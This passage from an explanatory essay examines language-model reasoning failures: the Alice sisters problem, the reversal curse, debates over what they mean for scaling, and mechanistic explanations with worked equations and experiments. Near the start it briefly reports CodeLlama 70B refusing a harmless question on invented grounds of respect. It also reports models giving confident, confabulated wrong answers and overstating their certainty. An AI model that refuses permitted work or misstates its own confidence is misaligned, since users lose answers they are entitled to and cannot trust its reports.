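The wrong answers often came with persuasive explanations, which Nezhurina and colleagues call confabulations. Command R+ described its wrong result as "the definitive answer". When asked for three different solutions, it suggested in one of them that some of the sisters might identify as non-binary, which would make the number uncertain. CodeLlama 70B refused to answer, citing respect for a person with Down syndrome, though the question mentioned no such person. When asked how confident they were, most models claimed high certainty even when they were wrong. When urged to reconsider, they usually agreed to look again but did not find the mistake.

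A common remedy for unreliable answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. For the family with 4 sisters and 1 brother, however, the most frequent answer from GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus over 60 trials was 4, which is wrong, so voting would have eliminated their occasional correct answers. For the family with 4 brothers and 1 sister, the same three models mostly answered correctly, and voting would have removed the remaining errors. Voting would therefore have widened the gap in accuracy between the two versions of the problem.

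### What could produce the swings

The results don't fit the obvious shortcuts a model could use to get some variations right without understanding the problem. Repeating the number of sisters is wrong in all four cases. Adding the brothers and sisters gives 9, 6, 5 and 5, which is right only for the family with one brother, the one GPT-4 almost always got wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues read the stronger models' correct answers and found correct reasoning in them. Some of the weak models reached the right answer by luck, when several errors cancelled out, and the researchers marked these answers as wrong by hand.

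Some evidence suggests that language models handle different numbers in different ways. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics" and classifies individual units in the network by the numbers they respond to or promote. One unit, for example, favours results from 4 to 6. Such heuristics could in principle make a model better at some sums than others, but they can't be the main cause here, because the models reached the same four answers without trouble in the control questions.

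A better explanation may be that the models have two competing tendencies, one to repeat the number next to the word "sisters" and the other to work out who the boy's sisters are. The stronger models' answers were nearly all either *M* or *M* + 1, as one would expect if each tendency sometimes prevailed. The effect of adding "Alice is female" also fits, since reminding a model that Alice is a girl would make it more likely to count her.

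On this explanation, the models had the rule but applied it inconsistently. Even then, the swings show a failure to generalize, but they don't show that the models lacked the rule altogether. Nezhurina and colleagues write in the preprint that they do not infer a complete absence of reasoning, and they call the reasoning they observed fragile.

The size of the swings may also exaggerate the difference between the variations. When a model picks its next word, a setting called temperature determines how strongly it favours the most likely one. Nezhurina and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.1, which raises the ratio between two words' probabilities to the tenth power. If a model leaned towards the right number by 60 to 40 at the decisive word, it would choose that number about 98 per cent of the time. If it leaned the other way by the same margin, it would choose it about 2 per cent of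 the time. A moderate shift in preference could therefore turn almost constant failure into almost constant success, and a success rate near 1 need not mean that the model was sure of its answer. This calculation is only illustrative, because a written-out solution involves many such choices. The researchers also report that other settings left the main pattern unchanged.

It is also unclear whether the numbers cause the swings. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the variations as differing only in their numbers, but Helmholtz's *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (2024), a report on the research blog of the German association to which the Jülich centre belongs, mentions that the order of brothers and sisters varied too. A single brother or sister also changes the grammar. GPT-4's most extreme swing was between a version with "4 sisters" and "1 brother" and a version with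 "4 brothers" and "1 sister", which have the same numerals in the same places.

Order alone doesn't explain the results either. After the researchers added "Alice is female", GPT-4o did well on one sentence that put the sisters first and one that put the brothers first. In both, the brothers outnumber the sisters, there are exactly four brothers, and the answer is small. Four variations are too few to show which of these features mattered. Adding 60 to the numbers doesn't help, because it changes neither the order nor which group is larger. Testing every pair of numbers from 1 to 7 in both orders would take 98 sentences and would distinguish most of these explanations.

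None of these features should matter to someone who understands the question, so uncertainty about the cause doesn't excuse the failures. But it limits what one can conclude about what the models lacked. More direct evidence comes from another experiment in the preprint, which replaced the numbers with letters so that the answer was *M* + 1. Most models failed to give it, and showing them solved examples with ordinary numbers did not help. This supports the stronger reading that the models had no general rule to state, although a question about "X brothers" is unusual and may have caused difficulties of its own.

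Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge the lack of diversity in their problems as a key limitation, and suggest automatically generating variations across many more types. They did try a few other templates. In one, Alice has male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters, and everyone is friends with everyone else. In another, Alice has a brother called Bob, and the model has to work out the number of her brothers from the number of his. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus showed strong swings on these too, so the weakness was not confined to one sentence. But the templates are similar, since in each the model has to include a person whom the stated number leaves out.

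The failures were much less dramatic on a broader set of problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by varying GSM8K problems in a similar way. According to Nezhurina and colleagues, GPT-4o's success rate varied by only 0.07 on GSM-Symbolic, compared with 0.67 on the Alice problem, and Llama 3 8B got more than 69 per cent right, compared with less than 15 per cent. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K-like problems in training, which would hide the weakness. It is also possible that the Alice problem happens to expose a specific weakness, and that the same models handled most simple word problems more consistently.

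## Two readings: a limit of the method, or a fault that can be repaired

Within days of its publication, people were debating what the reversal curse meant for scaling. Some critics saw a limit of the method itself. They held that a network trained to predict text learns associations, and that making it larger will not turn those associations into general rules. Others saw a side effect of one way of training, and thought developers could remove it while keeping everything else. Most of the arguments date from late 2023 and concern reversed facts, because the Alice problem did not appear until summer 2024.

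### Marcus's counterexample

In September 2023, Marcus wrote about the result and asked whether anyone could really call general intelligence close when models still failed on such an elementary relationship. He argued that their training text must contain billions of examples of symmetrical relationships, so a shortage of examples could not explain the failure.

He then borrowed an argument from mathematics. If someone conjectures that all odd numbers are prime, then 3, 5 and 7 seem to support the conjecture, but 9 refutes it and no later success can rescue it. Marcus complained that people who discuss neural networks do the opposite and let impressive successes outweigh the failures. (The comparison only works if the claim about neural networks is as universal as the one about odd numbers.)

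Marcus calls the models' knowledge "pointillistic", meaning that their answers depend on the exact wording of the question and on what happened to be in the training text. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, but it could name her son only when the prompt included their relationship. Marcus saw that success as part of the problem, though many people found it reassuring, because he thinks a system that handles an abstraction in one setting should be able to use it in another without special prompting.

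He also anticipated the reply that people fail to recall things they know. He wrote in a footnote that nobody would want a calculator to be slower and less accurate on 999.252 × 13.1 than on 100 × 13 just because a person would be.

Marcus concluded that the field needed new mechanisms or different approaches altogether. He suggested neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Berglund and colleagues observe that the problem does not arise in a traditional knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them), because identity is symmetrical there. Marcus thought such additions already helped Microsoft's Bing with well-known facts, but he expected it to have trouble with the invented people of the first experiment.

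Part of his essay is about why people resist such results. He recalls that when he found in 1998 that the neural networks of the day had great trouble generalizing identity, most people did not believe him, and one peer reviewer accused him of a "terrorist attack on connectionism". When he congratulated Owain Evans, who led the reversal study, Evans told him that some people had been very surprised because they had thought models couldn't have such a basic limitation. Their surprise matters because a failure that believers in scaling did not expect is worse for their view than one they had predicted.

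Other readers agreed with Marcus in milder terms. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log said that few recent arguments had made such a clear case for neurosymbolic AI, or at least against expecting bigger language models to solve everything. The result reminded one commenter of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where a pupil taught during sleep can recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa but cannot say which river is the longest.

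*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2026) gives a technical version of this reading. It conjectures that the curse arises because transformers, the network design behind today's language models, represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle it with others. The paper links this weakness to the binding problem, the question of how a brain or a machine ties together separate pieces of information that belong to one thing. Such a fault would be harder to repair than a gap in the training data, but the hypothesis leaves open how large a change of design the repair would need.

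### What high scores are worth

The sceptic in Dwarkesh Patel's dialogue of December 2023 uses the reversal curse as part of a broader case. The sceptic argues that tests of memory could not be a good measure of intelligence, because models already seemed to match or beat the average person on them, yet even enthusiasts admitted that the models were much less intelligent than people. The sceptic adds that the models of the time did very poorly on tests of long or abstract work. GPT-4 scored 1.7 per cent on SWE-bench, where a model has to complete changes to software projects on its own.

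The sceptic argues that a model trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input still doesn't understand that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. The sceptic concludes that we lack evidence that scaling has worked so far, let alone that it will continue to work.

The sceptic also estimates that an AI that could write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more text than developers have, or 2 billion years' worth. If 20,000 years' worth has not brought models close to human performance, the sceptic sees little reason to trust that 2 billion would, just as adding jet fuel will not get an aeroplane to the Moon. An appendix to the dialogue gives the example of a child who hears that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system and at once understands the night sky differently. Nobody can give a model a single copy of Copernicus and have the idea inform all its later answers.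 The same complaint applies on a smaller scale to the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact but can use it in only one direction.

In 2024, Nezhurina and colleagues used the Alice problem to challenge a common argument for scaling. The argument is that scaling laws predict better generalization in larger models, and that large models' high scores on standard tests confirm the prediction. But models that scored above 90 per cent on school mathematics failed to count a boy's sisters reliably, a weakness their scores had not revealed. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore write that the claim that benchmarks reflect generalization and reasoning "cannot be upheld". If that is right, the high scores made the models look more capable than they were, and the steady rise in scores supports the strong claim for scaling much less than it seemed to.

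They propose a less radical remedy than Marcus does. They ask for new benchmarks that expose such deficits, so that developers can see what to improve. Someone who thinks the fault can be repaired could accept all of this.

### A curve that stays flat

The best evidence for a limit of the method is the comparison of model sizes in the first reversal experiment. If the formula of Kaplan and colleagues holds for models that large, the 500-fold increase in size from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest lowers the loss by about 38 per cent. The increase did not improve performance on reversed questions.

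This is a problem for the usual defence of scaling, that much more of it is still to come. The believer in Patel's dialogue says the world could scale GPT-4 up another 10,000 times before spending one per cent of its economic output. That reply works when an ability is improving slowly, because one can use the trend to estimate when the ability will be adequate. Scores that stay at zero provide no basis for such an estimate. Berglund and colleagues found no progress in the models' probabilities either, so the believer cannot argue that the zero scores hid some.

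Larger models did better on the Alice problem on average, so it is not a second case of performance staying flat with scale. Critics who cite it have to rely on the swings in accuracy between versions of the problem.

Even the flat curve supports a narrower conclusion than some critics drew from it. A sentence that puts the name first gives a large model no more practice at the reversed question than it gives a small one. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, found the result unsurprising for a related reason. He thinks models store such facts in something like a one-way lookup table. If the problem is what models practise, the curve shows that making them larger won't fix it, though another change might.

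### The case for a repairable fault

Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the introduction of their paper on LessWrong, a forum many people interested in AI safety read. In one of the first replies, a user called leogao praised the paper and thought the failure was probably representative of a broader class. But leogao wrote that such limitations do not imply that machine learning cannot lead to general intelligence, that general intelligence is far off, or that it will have the same limitations when it arrives.

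The reply did not deny that the ability matters. Leogao wrote that a future general intelligence that learns that A is B will probably also know that B is A, but that this ability need not emerge gradually along a curve researchers can extrapolate. It might appear abruptly, or someone might invent an algorithm that provides it. Leogao added that the GPT models had shown how useful systems could be despite such failures.

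This argument weakens the inference from the flat curve to a distant date for general intelligence, but it does less to weaken the strong claim about scaling. If a new algorithm supplies the missing ability, then more weights, text and computing power were not enough, even if general intelligence follows soon afterwards. People can therefore agree that scaling alone will fail and still disagree by decades about when general intelligence will arrive.

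Gwern, whose 2020 essay was a well-known statement of the strong claim, questioned whether the failure mattered. Gwern argued that if a critic shows that an approximate system departs from an ideal such as logic, but cannot show that this harms its performance on anything important, the critic may have discredited the ideal instead of the system. Gwern quoted Wittgenstein's remark that a contradiction in arithmetic would only prove that an arithmetic containing one could serve very well.

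Applied to reversed facts, the argument is that the reversed questions people care about will appear in the training text, where a model can memorize the answers, and that failing on the rest matters little. Hardly anyone wants to know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. A general rule for reversal would also be harder to learn than it looks, because a model would have to apply it only where it holds, and not conclude from "A mothered B" that B mothered A.

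Gwern took one objection fairly seriously. Perhaps models had managed without reversal because they had so much else to learn, and once they had mastered the common questions, the rare ones would hold them back and the scaling curves would flatten. Gwern doubted that the effect would be large, since people had been predicting such a slowdown for six years, but suggested adding reversed data to pre-training to see whether the scaling curves changed.

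Evans agreed about facts that many people care about, since texts tend to state them in both orders. But he replied that a model doing original scientific research needs to use facts that are new, underrated or misunderstood, and few texts contain those. This is a good answer to the dilemma, because such facts are important even though they are rare. It is somewhat weaker when a scientist can put the relevant papers in the prompt, where models reverse facts easily. Even then, somebody has to find the right papers, and a model that can recall a fact in only one direction may not know what to search for.

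At least one of the curse's discoverers was closer to Gwern on its practical importance. When a reader asked why the team had published a result that might help developers build more capable models, a team member answered that it probably wouldn't help them much. The team member's reasons were that nobody had noticed the problem before, that many facts appear in both orders during training, and that developers who wanted to avoid it could already have switched to bidirectional models, which learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides.

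### Would a repair count?

Gwern also considered the fix obvious. Developers don't have to train these networks only from left to right. They could reverse half of the training texts, so that a model also learned to predict earlier words from later ones. Gwern wrote that someone who had sung the alphabet backwards as often as forwards in childhood would have little trouble reciting it backwards. In a later comment, Gwern reported that early studies of reversed training seemed to support this.

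Another commenter also expected training on reversed text to work, but thought it would sidestep the interesting problem, because a model that sees every fact in both orders no longer has to infer one from the other. A member of the team made a similar distinction. They had been looking for a case in which a model infers "B is A" without having seen any document in which B comes before A, and training on reversed text cannot provide such a case.

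Gwern thought this objection assumed that human brains learn a fact in one direction and then derive the other, so that training a network in both counts as cheating. But nobody knows how brains do it, and they may practise in both directions too. Evans had a rather similar guess, which he called highly speculative. He thought that people learn in one direction, but that when they memorize a fact they will need both ways, they usually repeat it to themselves in both orders, as a student of Spanish might with "casa, house, casa, house".

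A repair can be judged by two standards. A user who only wants correct answers can ignore how the model produces them. But the method matters for judging whether models generalize, because a model that must be trained on each fact in both orders has not learned that one order implies the other.

### Chimpanzees and Patel's odds

The believer in Patel's dialogue compares language models with apes. Researchers could surely find fragilities in chimpanzee cognition "far more damning than the reversal curse", the believer says, but these would not show that primate brains had a fundamental limit that a threefold increase in size and some finetuning couldn't fix. The believer cites Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work showing that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that mass. On this view, a mind can fail in embarrassing ways and still need only modest enlargement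 to match ours. However, the believer doesn't name any of the chimpanzee's fragilities, and Patel put the passage in an appendix on topics he felt he did not understand well enough.

The believer also says GPT-4 had overcome all the criticisms of neural networks that sceptics had recorded in advance. Marcus would dispute that. He says his 2001 book gave principled reasons to expect failures of this kind, and GPT-4 had just shown one.

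At the end of the dialogue, Patel tentatively gives a 70 per cent chance that scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware will together lead to general intelligence by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the sceptic is right and language models and anything like them will not get there. The 70 per cent covers more than the strong claim for scaling, because it includes better algorithms, and a new training method that cured the reversal curse would count towards it. The two outcomes also omit the possibility that the same approach succeeds after 2040. Patel has in mind AI that could automate most cognitive labour, a more economic standard than matching a well-educated adult.

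He worried mainly about the supply of data. He thought that if models could not learn from text that they or other models had generated, they would never get near the lowest theoretically possible loss. He did not mention the reversal curse when he explained his odds, but he did say that the generality of the benchmarks was debatable. His sceptic had raised the same doubt with the Tom Cruise question.

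### Where the readings overlap

Berglund and colleagues do not fully adopt either reading. The abstract of the 2023 version of their paper said that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". In a later version, they removed that phrase from the abstract and added that models can deduce the reverse when the fact is in the prompt. They kept the appeal to logic in the introduction as "one perspective", which they call a simplification.

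The description that they stand by is a failure of meta-learning, which means learning from the training text how to learn from further text. This is their argument from the way people vary the order in which they mention things, and they also state it formally. Take a name *n* and a description *d* that some text joins in the sentence "*n* is *d*". Then take a name *n′* and a description *d′* that both occur in the training text, and pair them at random. Berglund and colleagues claim that

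P("*d* is *n*") > P("*d′* is *n′*")

where P is the probability of finding the sentence in the training text. A good meta-learner would pick up this regularity, and the models they tested did not.

Both sides can use this. Marcus can point to a pattern that runs through the whole training text but that the models missed. Gwern's complaint about logical ideals doesn't apply here, because the standard is the models' own task of predicting text. Gwern can still reply that the regularity improves prediction too little to be worth learning, which experiments could settle. To anyone who hopes for a repair, failing to learn a pattern in text looks like a problem that better training might solve.

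Marcus and leogao also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Marcus asked for new mechanisms, and leogao allowed that the ability to reverse facts might come from a future algorithm. They differ mainly on how much the new ideas would have to depart from existing methods, and on what the need for new ideas implies about timelines.

The disagreement that remains turns on five questions.

1. Why does training on "A is B" fail to teach "B is A"? If the cause is the order in which models practise, different data may be enough. If it is the way in which transformers represent concepts, developers may need a different design.
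2. When a cure works, has the model learned a rule that it can apply to a fact it has met in only one order?
3. Do frontier models still fail reversed questions about facts in their weights? The flat curve ended with GPT-3.
4. Do frontier models still give right answers to one version of a simple problem and wrong answers to another? The answer may differ from that for reversed facts, since the Alice problem puts everything the model needs in the prompt.
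5. If a simple failure did persist, would it show that scaling cannot lead to general intelligence? For Marcus, one clear counterexample is enough to end talk of being close, whereas Gwern would first want to see what useful work the failure prevents.

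## Why learning "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

As the Tereshkova example showed, left-to-right training gives a model practice at recalling a fact in only one direction. It is harder to explain why that practice doesn't carry over to the other direction, and researchers have proposed several answers that lead to different predictions.

### One step of training

Take a language of four words, A, B, C and D, and a model that is just a table of scores. The table has a row for each word the model may have just read and a column for each word that may come next. The model turns scores into probabilities with the formula

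P(*y* | *x*) = e^S(*x*,*y*) / Σ e^S(*x*,*z*)

where S(*x*,*y*) is the score of *y* in row *x*, and the sum runs over all four words *z*. All sixteen scores start at zero, so each word has a probability of 0.25 in every row.

We now train the model on the sentence "A B". The loss is −ln P(B | A), which starts at 1.39. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each score in proportion to its effect on the loss. With a step size of 1, the score of the word that came next rises by one minus its current probability, and every other score in that row falls by its own current probability. The table then looks like this.

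| Word just read | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A is now e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 0.475. A second step raises it to about 0.65, and it approaches 1 with more steps. The probability of A after B depends only on row B, so it stays at 0.25 no matter how long training lasts.

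Examples of reversal don't help this model. If the text also contains "C D" and "D C", training fills in rows C and D but leaves row B blank. The table has nowhere to record that such sentences can be reversed. Making the table larger only adds rows, each of which the model has to learn separately.

Bayes' rule does connect the two directions. If all four words are equally likely to start a sentence, then after one training step the probability that a sentence ending in B began with A is

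0.475 / (0.475 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.39.

So the table contains information about the reversed direction. Anyone could extract it by trying each word as the beginning and checking which one makes B most likely. But the model answers using only row B, and training never compares that row with what Bayes' rule implies.

Obeying Bayes' rule would not be enough for a model to answer a reversed question, because the rule gives the word that probably came before B, while the answer to a reversed question comes after B. Jeon and colleagues make this point about diffusion language models, which learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a text. Learning to fill the gap before "is B" does not by itself explain why such a model can also fill a gap after "B is".

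### From the table to a transformer

The table is a special case of a model that Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. In their model, each word has a fixed vector (a list of numbers), and the score of *y* after *x* is *x*ᵀΘ*y*, where training adjusts the matrix Θ. If each word's vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, Θ is the score table. With random vectors, the scores are not fully separate, so a training step that raises the A-to-B score might also raise the B-to-A score slightly.

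Zhu and colleagues proved that this leakage is negligible when the vectors are long enough. Their training set contained many pairs in both directions and one pair in only one direction. Write L for the training loss and L_rev for the loss on the missing direction. For any small positive ε, sufficiently long vectors make it very likely that throughout training

L_rev(now) / L_rev(start) ≥ (L(now) / L(start))^ε.

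If ε = 0.01, for example, training could cut the ordinary loss to a thousandth of its starting value and still leave the reversed loss at 93 per cent or more of its own starting value.

They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, under simplifying assumptions such as single-token names and weights that start at zero. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but stays at or below 1/*M* in the other, where *M* is the size of the vocabulary, so the model does no better in that direction than guessing at random.

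Real models have many layers, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer on 200 made-up pairs, 140 in both directions and 60 in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but the probability it gave to the right answer in the 60 missing directions stayed the same or fell. The model's scores from each word to its partner were large for the directions it had trained on and close to zero for the others, as in the table.

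A different loss could force the scores to be symmetrical, but a model trained that way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John". The same analysis also predicts that a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences will not directly connect A with C, though it can connect them by writing out the step through B.

Nanda compared a model's stored facts to a one-way lookup table and sketched how a full-sized model might store one entry. In his sketch, when the model reads "Cruise", attention in an early layer passes along the information that the previous word was "Tom". A later unit responds to that combination and promotes "Mary" as the next word, followed by "Lee" and "Pfeiffer". The hard parts are recognising Tom Cruise among all possible inputs and connecting him to the right output. Nothing in this mechanism recognises Mary Lee Pfeiffer as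 an input, so the reversed fact would need its own entry. Nanda wrote that he could not see a reasonable way for a transformer to implement the symmetry. His sketch was an educated guess based on what researchers knew about transformers, and he had not traced this fact through GPT-4.

### The order of prediction

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, blame the training objective, which is the quantity that training tries to improve. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a two-word text is

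P(*x*₁, *x*₂) = P(*x*₁) P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) = P(*x*₂) P(*x*₁ | *x*₂).

In the second product, P(*x*₁ | *x*₂) is the probability of the earlier word given the later one. The probability of a text of *D* pieces can be written as a product like this in *D*! orders, or 120 for five pieces. A perfect model of the text would give it the same probability in every order. But ordinary training fits only the left-to-right order, and a model that is excellent at that one can still be very poor at the rest. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as one instance of it.

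Their account predicts that training on text with its pieces in reverse order will not help if names have more than one piece, because a model trained to write "Cruise Tom" has not been trained to write "Tom Cruise". Hiding a fixed share of the pieces and training the model to fill them in should also work badly, since a name may be longer than the usual gap. Hiding a share that varies at random from almost nothing to almost everything should work, because the model then learns to predict any part of the text from any other.

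Kitouni and colleagues tested this on invented pairs of keys and values, each made of several pieces. They trained the models on all the pairs and on some of the questions, then asked the remaining questions.

| Training objective | Forward questions correct | Reversed questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, with piece-by-piece reversed copies | 100% | 0% |
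| Filling gaps, fixed share hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Filling gaps, random share hidden | 100% | 100% |

The main experiments used a different network design for each objective, so the design could have caused the differences. But the researchers also tested all the objectives on a single design and reported consistent results.

The pattern was the same but weaker on more realistic text. Random gap-filling reached 68 per cent accuracy at naming an invented person from a date of birth, while left-to-right training reached 0 per cent. The reversed direction also took many times as much training as the forward one. On reversed questions about Wikipedia passages, a small gap-filling model scored 7.9 per cent and a left-to-right model of the same size scored 4.3 per cent. Mistral 7B, a left-to-right model about 70 times as large, scored 5.2 per cent after finetuning on the passages, about the same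 as before. It scored 21 per cent on forward questions.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) showed that two gap-filling methods that overcome the curse stop working if they never hide the item a reversed question would ask for. With only this change, accuracy on reversed questions about the invented celebrities from the first reversal experiment fell to zero, from 86.4 per cent with one method and 45.0 per cent with the other. Accuracy also fell to zero on the two other datasets where the change was possible.

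One of these methods used an ordinary left-to-right transformer, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues showed it a copy of each sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence, so that it had to work out the missing words from what came after them. The model learned to reverse facts, so left-to-right attention does not by itself prevent this. The result also fits Nanda's picture quite well, because inside the model a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two unrelated facts, as if they were stored as separate entries.

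### Looking things up by name

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Zhengkai Lin and colleagues found that models that had learned a fact in one direction could only sometimes use it when a question supplied the item that came first. They finetuned several chat models on the invented celebrities and asked open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

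| Order in training | Item asked for | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description (forward) | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Name (reversed) | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name (forward) | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | Description (reversed) | 4.9% | 28.1% |

The scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the reply. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the multiple-choice questions.

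For name-first facts, giving the model four names to choose from almost removes the curse. This fits a one-way table, because the model can look up each name in the forward direction and check which description matches. Applying Bayes' rule would require the same search, but over every name the model knows. Options gave almost no help with description-first facts, even though those names and descriptions also appeared together in training. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the model picks whichever name appeared near the description.

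In the third row, the model had learned to go from the description to the name, and it usually produced the name when asked an open-ended question. But when the same name was one of four options, it did little better than chance. Neither the gradient argument nor the factorization curse predicts this result.

Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal curse to models' tendency to recall facts starting from names. They asked four finetuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The name was the subject of the recalled fact in 70 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of question, even when training had put the description first. The models could not recall those description-first facts from the name, and made things up instead. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him over Uriah Hawthorne, the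 correct answer. Models without this finetuning also started from the name in over 90 per cent of cases when the questions were about real celebrities. Measurements of which words most influenced the answer supported the same explanation.

Training on the description-first facts 20 times instead of 3 did not reduce this tendency. Training on multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved the answers about those people, but the rest stayed near chance.

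Lin and colleagues do not know where the habit comes from, but suggest that it may reflect how people write, since English sentences tend to start with a familiar subject and end with longer or newer information. If so, pre-training text affects where a model starts its search for a fact, as well as determining which facts appear in which order. The experiments covered only open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 13 billion weights, so they cannot show whether the leading commercial models of the time had the same habit.

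### One person, two representations

None of this fully explains why a model fails to learn the general pattern. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions, and it still failed to infer the reverse of the other 60. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun conjecture that the failure comes from how a transformer represents people and things.

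When a transformer reads "Tom Cruise", its early layers combine the pieces of the name into an internal state that represents him. Before it writes "Tom Cruise", its late layers build a state that makes "Tom" the likely next word. Nothing in ordinary training forces these two states to match. Learning that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer links the state for reading his name to the state for writing hers. The reversed question needs a link from the state for reading her name to the state for writing his, and the network may represent these as if they were two other people. Wang and Sun call this mismatch inconsistency. They also attribute the reversal curse to entanglement, meaning that the representations of different people overlap, so learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about others.

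One experiment tested this idea by giving a transformer abstract entities to work with, so it did not have to assemble them from written names or spell them out again. The model learned to reverse facts it had seen in only one direction. When it had to work from written names, its accuracy on reversed questions was 0.0 per cent. The successful model had no more practice at the reversed facts than the failing one, so lack of practice can't be the whole explanation.

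Algebra shows why a shared representation could make such a difference. Suppose that A and B each have one vector, *a* and *b*, whether they appear in the question or the answer, and that a matrix *R* represents the relation between them. Let the score for answering B when asked about A be *a*ᵀ*Rb*. If the model uses the transposed matrix *R*ᵀ for the inverse relation, the score for answering A when asked about B is *b*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*a*, which is the same number. Training that moves *a* and *b* to raise one score therefore raises the other.

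This only works if learning changes the vectors. In their first proof, Zhu and colleagues kept the vectors fixed and put all the learning into the matrix, which ruled out this kind of transfer by assumption. Their 24-layer transformer still failed even though its vectors could change during training, which suggests that networks don't easily learn the shared solution.

Some networks do learn a structure of this kind, which mathematicians call bilinear. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, trained models on facts about family relations and probed them for it. In models without the reversal curse, a bilinear probe was accurate for every relation, most of all in the middle and later layers, but in models with the curse it was accurate for almost none. A simpler structure, in which each relation shifts a vector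 by a fixed amount, worked only for husbands and wives. The correlation between bilinear structure and avoiding the curse does not show which causes which, but it is what one would expect if Wang and Sun were right. Kim and colleagues attribute the bilinear structure to training on relational data, so the network design does not rule it out.

Wang and Sun's evidence is at most suggestive about large commercial models. A network that works with ready-made entities doesn't have to do most of what a language model does. Its success shows that written names cause the problem, but not exactly how. Wang and Sun did find that a model redesigned to predict representations instead of words could avoid the reversal curse.

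### Architecture, objective or data

If lack of practice is the only cause, the model should improve only when it is trained to produce A with B in its context. If poor binding is also a cause, linking the model's two versions of B might help even if it never practises the reversed fact.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They finetuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented married couples, without changing its design or its left-to-right objective. When trained only on sentences like "The husband of Alice is Bob", the model got almost none of the reversed questions right. When they added sentences that seem to convey nothing, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" rose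 to about 50 per cent, although no training sentence put Alice's name after Bob's. A similar test with parents and children had about the same result.

This could not happen in the four-word table, where training on "B B" would raise the B-to-B score and lower the B-to-A score. A transformer, however, computes its scores by multiplying matrices, so the scores are not independent. Ma and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, gradient descent then favours score tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows of a table resemble each other.

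A table with only the words A and B shows the effect. Suppose training requires an A-to-B score of 1 and leaves the B-to-A score, *x*, free. If the A-to-A and B-to-B scores are 0, the nuclear norm is 1 + *x* for *x* ≥ 0, so minimizing it sets *x* to 0 and the model learns nothing about the reverse. If sentences such as "A is A" and "B is B" hold those two scores at 1, the norm is √5, or about 2.24, when *x* = 0, but falls to its minimum of 2 when *x* = 1, so minimizing it fills in the reversed fact.

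The proof assumes that the model represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", as if pre-training had taught it that the relations are inverses. The practical result is also fragile. When the researchers replaced the sentence about Alice's husband with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse anything. The sentence that worked doesn't mention Bob, but it gives the model a strong hint about how husbands and wives are related. Even then, the model sometimes took a shortcut and answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

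Name length had a surprisingly large effect. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the "names" were numbers that the model handles as a single piece, about 50 per cent for two-piece names and 10 per cent for three-piece names. Wang and Sun also found that shorter names were easier to reverse. The gradient argument does not explain this, since the order of practice is the same whatever the length. The effect fits the idea that a transformer has trouble building one stable representation out of several pieces, though a longer name is also harder to produce without a mistake.

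The training objective is the immediate cause of the curse. Learning to predict "A is B" from left to right does not directly train a model to produce "B is A", though a different objective can. But in the experiment with invented couples, a left-to-right model learned some reversed facts without being trained on them directly, so the objective doesn't make the failure inevitable. The result also depends on which direction the training data states a fact in and whether other text helps the model connect the two directions.

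The role of architecture is the least settled part of the explanation. The experiment with Gemma showed that the one-way flow of attention is not the obstacle. The way transformers build and spell out names may well be an obstacle, and it is the best available explanation of why many two-way examples fail to teach a general rule. But most of the evidence for it comes from small networks and artificial facts, and nobody has yet shown how much of the failure it accounts for in a full-scale model trained on ordinary text.

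## Whether the cures teach a general rule

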